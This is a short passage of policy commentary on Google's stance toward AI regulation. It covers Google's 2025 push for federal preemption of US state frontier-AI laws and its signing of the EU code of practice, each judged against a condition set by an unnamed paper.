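In March 2025, about three weeks before the paper came out, Google asked the White House to support federal legislation that would prevent a patchwork of state laws on frontier AI. A single national standard would suit the paper's condition better than 50 different ones if it were at least as strict as the laws it replaced. Congress has not passed such a standard. If Congress overrode the state laws without setting one, American developers would lose their main binding duties on frontier safety, leaving the voluntary accord to fill the gap.

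Google took a different course in Europe, where it signed the EU's code of practice in 2025 while warning that the code and the AI Act could slow the development and use of AI. Google could have refused to sign, as Meta did, but the Act would still have applied to it. By signing, Google agreed to show its risk assessments to a regulator that can reject them and impose large fines. This does more to meet the paper's condition than anything Google has signed in the United States, because the regulator can also act against rivals that did not sign.
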